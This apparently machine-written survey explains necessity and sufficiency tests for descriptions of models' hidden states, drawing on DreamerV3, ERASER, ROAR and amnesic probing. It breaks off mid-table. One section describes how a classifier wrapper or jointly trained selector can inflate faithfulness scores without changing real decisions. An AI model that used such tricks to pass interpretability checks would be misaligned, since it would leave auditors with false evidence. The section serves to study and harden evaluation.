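# Testing descriptions of an agent's internal state by removing what they mention and what they omit

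## What a description of an agent's hidden state claims, and two ways to test it

An artificial agent that plays a video game or steers a robot converts its sensor readings into a long list of numbers and computes its next action from that list. The list is called the agent's latent state because it appears in neither the input nor the output. People who build or audit agents want to know what the numbers represent, and several methods now attach sentences to them, such as "the agent is heading for the key and has seen the guard". A description is a text like this, or a set of labels that serves the same purpose. A claim is the smallest part of a description that can be true or false by itself, so the sentence about the key and the guard contains two claims.

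Two interventions can test a description of an agent's hidden state. In a necessity test, the experimenter removes the information that a claim in the description mentions and measures how much the agent's behaviour changes. In a sufficiency test, the experimenter keeps everything the description mentions, perturbs everything it omits, and measures the same change. If the description captures what drives the agent, behaviour should change substantially in the first test and hardly at all in the second. Researchers have run one or both tests on text classifiers, language models and game-playing agents. Nobody appears to have published a study that runs both on free-text descriptions of an agent that learns a model of its world, so any judgement about that case has to rely on the most similar studies.

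### The latent state of DreamerV3

A world-model agent learns to predict how its environment changes and uses those predictions to choose actions. DreamerV3 is the standard example. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft. *Nature* later published the work as *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*. Dreamer 4 followed in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), but recent work such as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses DreamerV3 as the representative world-model agent.

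At each time step t the agent receives an input x, in Minecraft a 64-by-64-pixel image together with inventory counts and a few readings such as health. It then computes two things:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The network f updates a recurrent memory h from the previous memory, the previous code z and the previous action a, without access to the current image. An encoder q then combines the memory with the new input and outputs probabilities, from which the agent samples the code z, a row of categorical variables. The memory and code form the state s = {h, z}, and a third network, the actor, draws the next action from a distribution π(a | s). In the default version, with 200 million parameters, h contains 8,192 numbers and each variable in z takes one of 64 values.

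The state s contains no words and no slot reserved for keys or guards. Any information that survives about a guard who left the picture three seconds ago is held in some unknown pattern across h. The actor receives only s, so anything that changes its action probabilities must act through s. Changes to s do affect the agent's behaviour. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) adjusted h by small gradient steps at the moment of decision, recomputed z from the adjusted h, and let the same actor choose. The agent did better at 3D navigation tasks without retraining.

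The state also holds a lot of information that the actor may never use. During training, a decoder network has to rebuild the input from h and z, and its errors shape what they contain. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes this design as requiring all information about the observations to pass through the hidden state. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different learning signals on a set of 14 tasks, the agent's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction signal and much less on the signals from predicting reward and value. So the state of a DreamerV3 agent in a blue corridor probably encodes the blue, because the decoder needs it to reconstruct the walls, whether or not the actor uses it.

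### How a true description can still mislead

Suppose a description of that agent reads "has the key, walls are blue", and both claims are correct. The usual way to check them is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a latent state. A probe that recovers the wall colour with 99% accuracy shows that the colour is in the state, but not whether the agent uses it. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of agents whose tasks depend on a hidden automaton, uses "recovers the state" to mean only that a linear classifier can read the automaton's state from the agent's features. A separate intervention tests whether the agent uses that information by editing the features along the probe's direction, checking whether the preferred action changes as the rules of the task predict, and comparing the result with a random edit of the same size.

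*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for Othello-GPT, a network trained on transcripts of Othello games. Probes can recover the position of the pieces from the network's internal state. Editing that internal board shifts the predicted moves to suit the edited position, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on this information.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain this distinction using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions: whether A goes along with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in this particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify claims on a higher one. Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe succeeds, researchers can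 say that refusal is decodable from a layer. A successful intervention also lets them say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) criticise a method in which one model describes an internal state in English and another model rebuilds the state from that description. They argue that a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. Fluent prose makes it easier to mistake one for the other. In their example, one clause ties the state to apologetic vocabulary such as "sorry", and a second says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The clause about vocabulary may already give the rebuilding model all it needs. In that case, the second clause could be replaced with a false one, such as their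 suggestion that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the description would score worse only if the new wording happened to make the rebuilt state less accurate.

For contrast, Šekrst and Geld cite a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. The researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, suppressed an internal feature associated with Texas and substituted one for California. The explanation's prediction could have failed, but the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

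If an agent is deciding about a door, a mention of blue walls in a description of its state might be padding, or it might be the most useful detail. We need an experiment to tell which, because common sense is unreliable here. Agents learn whatever was rewarded in training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) opens with a hypothetical robot whose choice depends on the colour of a pallet, a detail its user had no reason to think important. The paper extends DreamerV3 with a model that generates an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to prefer the action its user expected.

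### The two tests, defined

π(s) denotes the probabilities the actor assigns to the possible actions in state s, and d is a distance between two such sets of probabilities. A convenient choice for d is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the actor advances with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in another, and otherwise waits, the distance is 0.3. Comparing probabilities is better than comparing single sampled actions, because an agent that acts partly at random will sometimes change its action without any intervention.

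To redraw a piece of information is to replace it with a value drawn from some chosen distribution, which may by luck return the old value. Then:

necessity of claim m = mean of d( π(s), π(s with m redrawn) )

sufficiency gap = mean of d( π(s), π(s with omitted content redrawn and mentioned content held) )

The mean is over many redraws and, if the question is about the agent in general, over many states. A description whose gap is zero, or below an agreed tolerance, is complete only for the behaviour and the range of perturbations in the experiment. For example, a description that is complete for whether the agent advances or waits may be useless for predicting which way it will turn.

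*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces the ideas behind these tests through the philosophers J. L. Mackie and David Lewis to the causal models of Halpern and Pearl. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives a strict version for machine learning, in which a set of input features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features fixes the prediction whatever values the others take, and a contrastive reason if changing those features changes the prediction. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) relaxes sufficiency, requiring only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features are drawn from a distribution conditional on the fixed ones. For an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, this amounts to a sufficiency gap of at most 1 − δ. In research on text classifiers,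 the two tests are called "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", as *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) reports.

People who study the internals of language models use different terms. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. In noising, the experimenter copies internal values from a corrupted run into a clean one to find out what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter copies clean values into a corrupted run to find out what restores it. The paper links noising to necessity and denoising to sufficiency. When mentioned and omitted content sit in the same vector, denoising and the sufficiency test produce the same hybrid, with the mentioned part from the original state and the rest from elsewhere. According to *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous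 Systems* (2026), an engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs to know what suffices for it, while one who wants to avoid the failure needs to know what has to change.

To hold the mentioned content fixed when a description consists of labels, we keep the labels' values. A sentence is not a set of values, so a natural way to hold its content fixed is to swap in another state of which the same sentence is true. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a related idea. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a statement of which internal values can be replaced with values from other inputs without affecting behaviour. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), an earlier attempt to extend the two measures to written explanations, instead applied them to the input features that had been relevant to generating the explanation. That procedure tests the explainer's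 inputs but not the content of the sentence, which is what a reader relies on.

### A key, a door and a guard

A toy agent advances if no guard is near and either it has the key or the door is open; otherwise it waits. Its state records these three facts and whether the walls are blue. It currently has the key, the door is shut, no guard is near and the walls are blue, so it advances. The description of this state is "has the key, walls are blue", and both claims are true.

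We redraw each fact by flipping a fair coin. The coin returns the old value half the time, so the largest possible effect for a single fact is 0.5. Redrawing the key removes it half the time, and the agent then waits because the door is shut, so the key's necessity is 0.5. Redrawing the wall colour never changes what the agent does, so its necessity is 0. The sufficiency test holds the key and the colour fixed and redraws the door and the guard. The door makes no difference to an agent with the key, but the guard appears half the time and stops the agent, so the gap is 0.5. An empty description, which allows the experimenter to redraw all four facts, has a gap of 0.625, so the two true claims reduce the gap by only 0.125.

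We can fix the description by dropping the claim about the walls and adding one about the guard, which gives "has the key, no guard is near". Each claim now has a necessity of 0.5. The agent still advances every time we redraw the features the description omits, the door and the colour, so the gap is 0 and the description is complete.

If the door is now open and everything else stays the same, the repaired description is still true and its sufficiency gap is still 0. Redrawing the key alone no longer has any effect, because the agent can go through the open door, and redrawing the door alone has none because the agent has the key. Redrawing both has an effect of 0.25, because a quarter of the time the agent ends up with neither the key nor an open door.

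| Door at the start | Redrawn | Held | Chance that the agent stops advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | key | door, guard, colour | 0.5 |
| Shut | colour | key, door, guard | 0 |
| Shut | door, guard | key, colour | 0.5 |
| Shut | door, colour | key, guard | 0 |
| Shut | all four | nothing | 0.625 |
| Open | key | door, guard, colour | 0 |
| Open | door | key, guard, colour | 0 |
| Open | key, door | guard, colour | 0.25 |

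The same agent shows how keeping a description true differs from keeping the values of the facts it mentions. The description "has the key or is clear of guards" is true in the original situation. If the experimenter freezes the actual values of key and guard, the gap is 0 and the description looks complete. If the experimenter instead swaps in any state that fits the description, the agent may have the key but also a guard beside it, or may face a shut door with neither key nor guard. The description mentions the right facts but is too vague to determine the action. The agent advances in three of the six equally likely combinations of key, door and guard that fit it, so the gap is 0.5.

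Vagueness alone does not worsen a description's scores. "Can get through the doorway, no guard is near" does not distinguish between having a key and the door being open, but its gap is 0 because the agent advances in every state that fits it. When the door is open, its claim about the doorway has a necessity of 0.25, compared with 0 for the narrower claim about the key.

### What a pass or a failure can mean

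With the door open, the key and the wall colour both score zero on the necessity test, but for different reasons. The claim about the colour is idle, meaning that the behaviour does not depend on that information. The key is a redundant cause, meaning that the same information or an equivalent cause is also present elsewhere. We cannot distinguish these two cases from a null result on a single removal.

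Real networks do contain such stand-ins. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" in language models, which take over a task when another component fails, and compare them to such OR gates. The takeover is usually partial. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so the original component's effect looked smaller than it was but did not disappear. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows mathematically that whether inserting a component's value flips a decision depends on the contrast between the inserted value and the old one, while the effect of deleting the component depends on the size of its present contribution. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough contrast to flip the decision, each is sufficient on its own but may look dispensable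 when deleted.

In DreamerV3, the encoder computes z from h and the image, so a key on the screen may well leave traces in both h and z. Erasing those traces from h alone may therefore change nothing.

The remedy is to remove facts jointly, as with the key and the door, but the number of combinations grows quickly and the experimenter has to guess which facts belong together. Averaging over many states takes less work. If all combinations of facts are equally likely, the key has an average necessity of 0.125, because it matters only when the door is shut and no guard is near, while the wall colour has an average of 0. Averaging also helps with masking. When a guard stands beside the agent, the agent waits with or without the key, so redrawing the key has no effect even though no other fact has replaced it. However, an average measures how much a fact matters to the agent in general, and testing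 a description of one moment may require the value for that moment.

A large effect on the necessity test can be misleading, because the edit may have removed more than the claim mentioned. Latent states don't store the key separately, so an operation meant to erase it can also damage what the state encodes about the guard.

A failed sufficiency test is also ambiguous. The straightforward reading is that the description is incomplete and something it omits drives the behaviour, as the guard did. The other possibility is that the perturbed state is off-distribution, unlike any the network met in training, and the changed behaviour is an artefact. For example, if a memory h from a run with a guard close by is joined to a code z from an empty corridor, the actor receives a combination that never occurred in training. Cruder edits make this problem worse. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library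 for inspecting the models that score language models' answers, labels replacing internal values with zeros as out-of-distribution by construction. To limit the problem in their navigation agents, Benfeghoul and colleagues recomputed z after every change to h and penalised codes that drifted far from the original.

Swapping in a complete state from another real episode avoids the artefact, which is a good reason to prefer the sentence version of the test. But real states also contain correlations that can hide an omission. Suppose that no guard is near in 95% of the recorded states in which the agent has the key. Then "has the key" shows a gap of only 0.05 instead of 0.5 and looks nearly complete, even though it omits the guard, because the guard's position barely varies in the sample. Deliberately placing a guard nearby would expose the omission. A pass on the sufficiency test therefore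 holds only for the range of perturbations in the experiment. I see no way of sampling that avoids both problems, but an experimenter can at least run both versions and report the difference.

### The description that lists everything

A description can pass the sufficiency test without explaining anything. "Has the key, door is shut, no guard is near, walls are blue" omits nothing, so there is nothing to perturb and the gap is exactly 0. For DreamerV3, a printout of all 8,192 numbers in h, together with the code z, would also pass. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* notes that choosing every feature trivially guarantees sufficiency, and that larger sets are generally more likely to pass. At the other extreme, if an agent always advances, even an empty description of its state passes the test.

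A sufficiency gap therefore needs to be paired with a necessity test or a count of claims. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) describes the common assumption that smaller sufficient sets are more useful, which leads researchers to look for the smallest. But Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers who map the working parts of language models typically don't claim to have found the smallest set.

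The safe way to reach a complete description with no unnecessary claims is to delete one claim, retest the gap, and only then try the next. Deleting every claim with zero necessity at once works when the door is shut. This removes the claims about the walls and the door and keeps those about the key and the guard. When the door is open, the claims about the key and the door both have zero necessity, so both are deleted, and the remaining description, "no guard is near", has a gap of 0.25. Deleting one claim at a time instead leaves a complete description, either "has the key, no guard is near" or "door is open, no guard is near", depending on which claim the experimenter tries first.

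## Deleting the words a text classifier's rationale highlights, and deleting the rest

The two tests became a standard pair in research on text classifiers, models that assign a label to a text, such as "positive" to a film review. The descriptions in this research are simple. Each is a rationale, a set of words from the input that supposedly explains the label. Highlighting a word amounts to claiming that the classifier relied on it. An experimenter can test that claim by deleting words and running the classifier again, without examining the model's internals.

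*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct answer. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against Wikipedia and deciding from a medical article whether a treatment had an effect. Comparing a model's rationale with the human one shows whether the model's rationale looks sensible to people, but not whether the model used it to decide. The benchmark therefore adds two scores that depend only on the model's behaviour.

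### What the two scores measure

Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label on the full text x. Let p(x without r) be the probability it gives to the same label after the experimenter deletes the rationale r, and p(r) the probability when it sees only the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is a necessity test, because the experimenter measures it by deleting what the rationale mentions, although the name suggests a check on what the rationale leaves out. The name reflects the idea that if the rationale contains all the evidence, the rest of the text should no longer support the label. The sufficiency score does correspond to the sufficiency test, but a high score means that the rationale is insufficient.

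Both scores are computed by deleting words rather than redrawing them, and both can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the classifier became more confident in its prediction after the words that supposedly explained it were deleted.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example. The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. Deleting the rationale lowers this to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. To complete the example, suppose that the rationale is "like" and "great", and that the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.6 when it sees only these two words. Sufficiency is then 0.1, so deleting the rest of the review reduces the classifier's confidence only slightly.

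Many explanation methods give every word an importance score, so the experimenter has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in confidence. They do the same for sufficiency, keeping those words instead of deleting them. They call this average AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". In a 200-word review, the deletions remove 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 words. If confidence drops by 0.02, 0.08, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40, the total is 0.90. The formula divides this by six because it also counts the drop of 0 before any deletion, so the averaged comprehensiveness is 0.15.

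The benchmark's first results compare four ways of ranking words for the same classifier. Attention uses the weights with which the network combines its words. Gradients measure how strongly a tiny change in a word's numerical encoding would move the output. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to many altered copies of the text. The control is a random ranking. These are the averaged scores on film reviews and on e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another:

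| Dataset | Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | gradients | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

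LIME had the best value on each score in six of the seven datasets. The scores favor LIME because it builds its ranking by altering the text and recording the output, which is close to what they measure. Attention agreed better with the human highlights on film reviews but did worse than LIME on both scores. On e-SNLI, keeping the words that attention ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more than keeping random words did. Even LIME's sufficiency looks poor there, possibly because an e-SNLI input averages only 16 words and the smaller steps keep at most one or two.

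### Human rationales often score badly

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied both tests to the words people mark as justifying a label. It used six datasets and four kinds of classifier, ranging from logistic regression to the pretrained language model RoBERTa. The paper reverses the sufficiency score so that 1 is perfect, and counts negative differences as zero. For RoBERTa, the comprehensiveness of human rationales was between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC, equivalent to average losses of 0.23 and 0.15 in ERASER's terms. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, although RoBERTa was generally the most accurate model.

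Some of the failures occur because annotators left out evidence. One annotator marking the evidence for an album's release year left out the album's title, and the rationale had a sufficiency of 0.005. Another marked only one of two insults in a comment, and deleting it lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

In a third case, which is harder to interpret, an annotator justified the label "contradiction" by marking "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. Deleting these words removed almost all of the classifier's confidence (0.999), but showing it only these words restored almost none (a sufficiency of 0.002). Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, because the classifier had not learned the rule that a person would apply. But if we want to know what determines this classifier's output, a low score is the correct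 result for a rationale that explains only why the label is right. We cannot tell from the scores whether the classifier also needed other words or failed because the input was only two words long.

A fourth rationale was empty, because the comment contained no personal attack to mark. It had a sufficiency of 0.971, since the classifier predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text at all. The correction that Carton and colleagues propose is to measure from the empty input. Leaving aside their clipping of extreme values, normalised sufficiency is the share of the possible gain in confidence that the rationale delivers:

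[p(r) − p(empty)] / [p(x) − p(empty)]

An empty rationale now scores 0. With this correction, the rationales for "no attack" turned out to be barely more informative than no rationale.

They also measured accuracy when RoBERTa saw only the rationales. On MultiRC its accuracy rose, even though the sufficiency score suggested a loss of information. On e-SNLI accuracy fell, but it recovered significantly when they also trained the model on rationales. At least part of the apparent insufficiency on e-SNLI must therefore have come from the model's unfamiliarity with fragments.

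### How to raise both scores without changing the classifier's decisions

Hsia and colleagues showed that whoever controls a classifier can raise both scores without changing its predictions or rationales on ordinary text. This is possible because isolated words and reviews with words missing are easy to distinguish from normal reviews. The researchers trained a second model, a case detector, to recognise whether an input is an original text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale missing. In the last two cases, the detector also identifies the label that the rationale supported.

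A wrapper around the classifier then returns the usual prediction for any text the detector labels as original. It gives "positive" a probability of 1 if the detector labels the text as a lone rationale for "positive", and 0 if it labels the text as one with such a rationale removed. For the short review above, this raises comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the highest possible value when p(x) is 0.7.

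On ERASER's film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based rationales from 0.18 to 0.89, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 92.4. Randomly chosen words with the wrapper did better on the two tests combined (0.77) than LIME without it (0.37). That comparison deserves some caution because the paper's table lists identical scores for random words on both of its datasets, which may be a copying error. The increases for the other methods do not depend on those scores.

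There is a limit to how far the two scores can go together. Subtracting one from the other gives:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = [p(x) − p(x without r)] − [p(x) − p(r)] = p(r) − p(x without r)

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so the difference cannot exceed 1. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so they state the same limit for a sum. Their wrapper reached this limit, to two decimal places, with LIME's rationales on the question-answering dataset BoolQ.

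The manipulation works so well because p(x) cancels in the derivation, so the combined score depends only on how the classifier treats the two artificial texts, not the real one. In the short review, the original classifier gets 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a perfect wrapper gets 1 − 0 = 1. An auditor who tests somebody else's model has to consider such deliberate manipulation. An honestly trained classifier has a milder but related problem, because ordinary training doesn't determine what it should do with a text that has many words deleted.

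### Lost information or unfamiliar input

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem can be in image classifiers. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but networks trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

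Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), is to delete the supposedly important pixels from both the training and the test images, train new networks, and measure how much accuracy they lose. In a small artificial task with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good, but with retraining it didn't drop until the 12 useless features were gone. On real photographs, three widely used gradient-based methods appeared to work without retraining but did no better than random rankings under ROAR.

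They also tried the counterpart of the sufficiency test, training the new networks on only the supposedly important pixels. The methods' results hardly differed, which is unsurprising if a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53% accuracy.

ROAR has a serious drawback for auditing a particular model, because it doesn't test the network that produced the explanation. If accuracy stays high after the deletion, a network can learn the task without those pixels, but the original network may still have used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in ROAR scores related to how blurry the importance maps are. ERASER avoids the change of model by reusing the existing classifier, so it still has the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

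Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, question part of Hooker's argument. They point out that, for one trained model, there is no doubt that the experimenter's change to the input caused the drop in confidence. Asking what would have happened if the model had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output also reflects accidents such as the random numbers from which training started.

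Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a placeholder called a mask. Every word then becomes the same input, one that training never taught the classifier to label. Suppose the classifier happens to give the mask a 0.9 probability of being positive. If it gave "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive, masking the word lowers that probability by 0.05. If it gave "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, masking the word lowers that probability by 0.85. The test suggests that "dreadful" matters a great deal and "excellent" hardly at all, although each was the entire input. Training the classifier again from a different random start might reverse the result.

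Translation can be used to test explanation methods without deleting words. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, gave multilingual classifiers the same sentences in several languages and checked whether an explanation method ranked corresponding words similarly. A gradient-based method averaged a correlation of 0.72, while LIME, the best performer on ERASER, averaged only 0.04. The inputs are natural text, but the test measures consistency across languages, so a method that always highlighted the first noun could do well without revealing anything about what the classifier uses.

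### Training the model to handle deletions

The other solution is to train the model on texts with deleted words before testing it. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

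Preparing the model for inputs with deleted words often made the explanation scores worse. When Hase and colleagues searched for good rationales by trying random ones and keeping the best, the comprehensiveness they could reach on BoolQ fell from 0.56 to 0.32. Sufficiency, where lower is better, rose from about −0.02 to 0.15 on SNLI, the dataset from which e-SNLI derives. They argue that the unprepared model's scores were inflated, because it is easier to find fragments that push its confidence to 0 or 1. On this view, the prepared model's scores are better evidence even though they are worse.

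Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the method by masking anywhere from none to all of the words in half of each fine-tuning batch and leaving the other half intact. They then run a statistical test on the model's internal activations to check whether texts masked according to an explanation resemble the randomly masked texts used in fine-tuning. The test can detect a mismatch but can't prove there is none.

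In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a preprint from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions. "Agreement" requires the explanation to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. "Validity" requires that the model has trained on those interventions or that its training explicitly prepared it for them. The company's language model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts with randomly masked words, so it has a trained response to a missing word. An ordinary classifier doesn't, so ERASER's deletions on it fail the validity condition whatever scores they produce. Guide Labs has an interest in a standard that its own model is built to meet, but the argument for the standard doesn't depend on that model.

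The rule also covers edits to internal states, where Guide Labs requires that edited values stay within the ranges observed in the model or come from sampled values. This requirement would still allow the mismatched DreamerV3 memory and code from the earlier example. A complete state from a real episode satisfies the rule without any special training.

Preparing a model for deletions doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation either. In some classifiers, one part selects a rationale and another part predicts the label from the selected words alone. ERASER treats these rationales as faithful by construction, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Hsia and colleagues point out that when the parts are trained together, the selector might pick a full stop for texts it classifies as positive and a comma for texts it classifies as negative. The punctuation is then sufficient for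 the second part to predict the label, but the first part has already determined it. An earlier metric, EVAL-X, is meant to detect such codes by giving the selected words to a separate model trained on randomly masked text, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple codes that still received the best possible score.

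## Removing a named concept from a hidden vector and resampling everything else

A hidden vector usually spreads each fact over many of its numbers, and each number contributes to many facts. To run the necessity test, an experimenter therefore has to find the directions that carry a fact and remove the vector's components along them. These directions are weighted sums of the numbers from which a simple classifier can predict the fact. Researchers developed the method on language models, using grammatical labels as the facts and the model's choice of word as the behaviour.

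### Projecting a property out of a vector

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from a language model's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. They used an algorithm from *Null It Out* (2020) called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It begins by training a linear classifier to predict the property from the vectors. For a property with two values, the classifier computes a weighted sum w·x and compares it with a threshold. INLP then projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which that sum is zero:

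x′ = x − w (w·x) / (w·w)

That classifier can no longer predict the property, but a new one often can by using a different direction. INLP therefore trains another classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats this until no new classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

A state of two numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let key be +1 if the agent has the key and −1 if it doesn't, and let guard be +1 if a guard is near and −1 if not. The first number in the state is key, and the second is key + guard. The four equally likely states are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). A guard is near in the first and third states.

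To erase the guard, INLP first finds the classifier that subtracts the first number from the second, which gives the guard exactly. Projecting out that direction moves the states to (1.5, 1.5), (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). A classifier that predicts "guard" whenever the numbers exceed 1 is still right for three of the four, so INLP runs a second round, which sends every state to (0, 0). This erases the key along with the guard, so if the agent now behaves differently, we can't tell which of the two it needed.

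Elazar and colleagues added two controls for this kind of damage. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions to test whether performance drops less. The second gives the model the correct label for the removed property and retrains the final step. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. In the example, restoring the guard label would not restore the key, so an agent that needed the key would fail this control.

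### What BERT uses to predict a word

Elazar and colleagues used BERT, which represents each word of a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers and predicts words from the final vectors. They removed six properties from those vectors: the word's grammatical relation to another word (its dependency label), its fine and coarse part-of-speech tags, its type of named entity, whether it begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

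| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
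| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can read phrase boundaries from BERT's hidden vectors with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing the phrase-boundary information made BERT's word predictions very slightly better. A description of one of these vectors that mentioned the start of a phrase would therefore be true, but it would mention information that BERT doesn't use to predict words.

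That conclusion applies only to this layer and this task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively. In that setting, the middle layers depended on phrase boundaries more than the other layers did.

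Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties. The paper gives the rank correlation as 8.5, which is impossible and presumably means 0.085. The values in the table do give a correlation close to zero if importance is the raw drop in accuracy. But the raw drop partly reflects how many directions INLP removed. If we subtract the drop caused by removing random directions, the rank correlation is about 0.58. Six properties are too few for either figure to be strong evidence, and the phrase-boundary result better supports the claim that a model can carry readable information without using it.

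The effect of removing a property also varied by type of word. When the word was hidden, removing its coarse part of speech cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. This difference makes sense, because knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final" after the removal.

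### A smaller edit gives a smaller effect

Removing 738 of 768 directions is not a targeted edit. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. One of them, mean projection, removes one direction per label: the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for the rest. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had proposed it as a replacement for INLP. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each method removes the property, with the random control in brackets.

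| Method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
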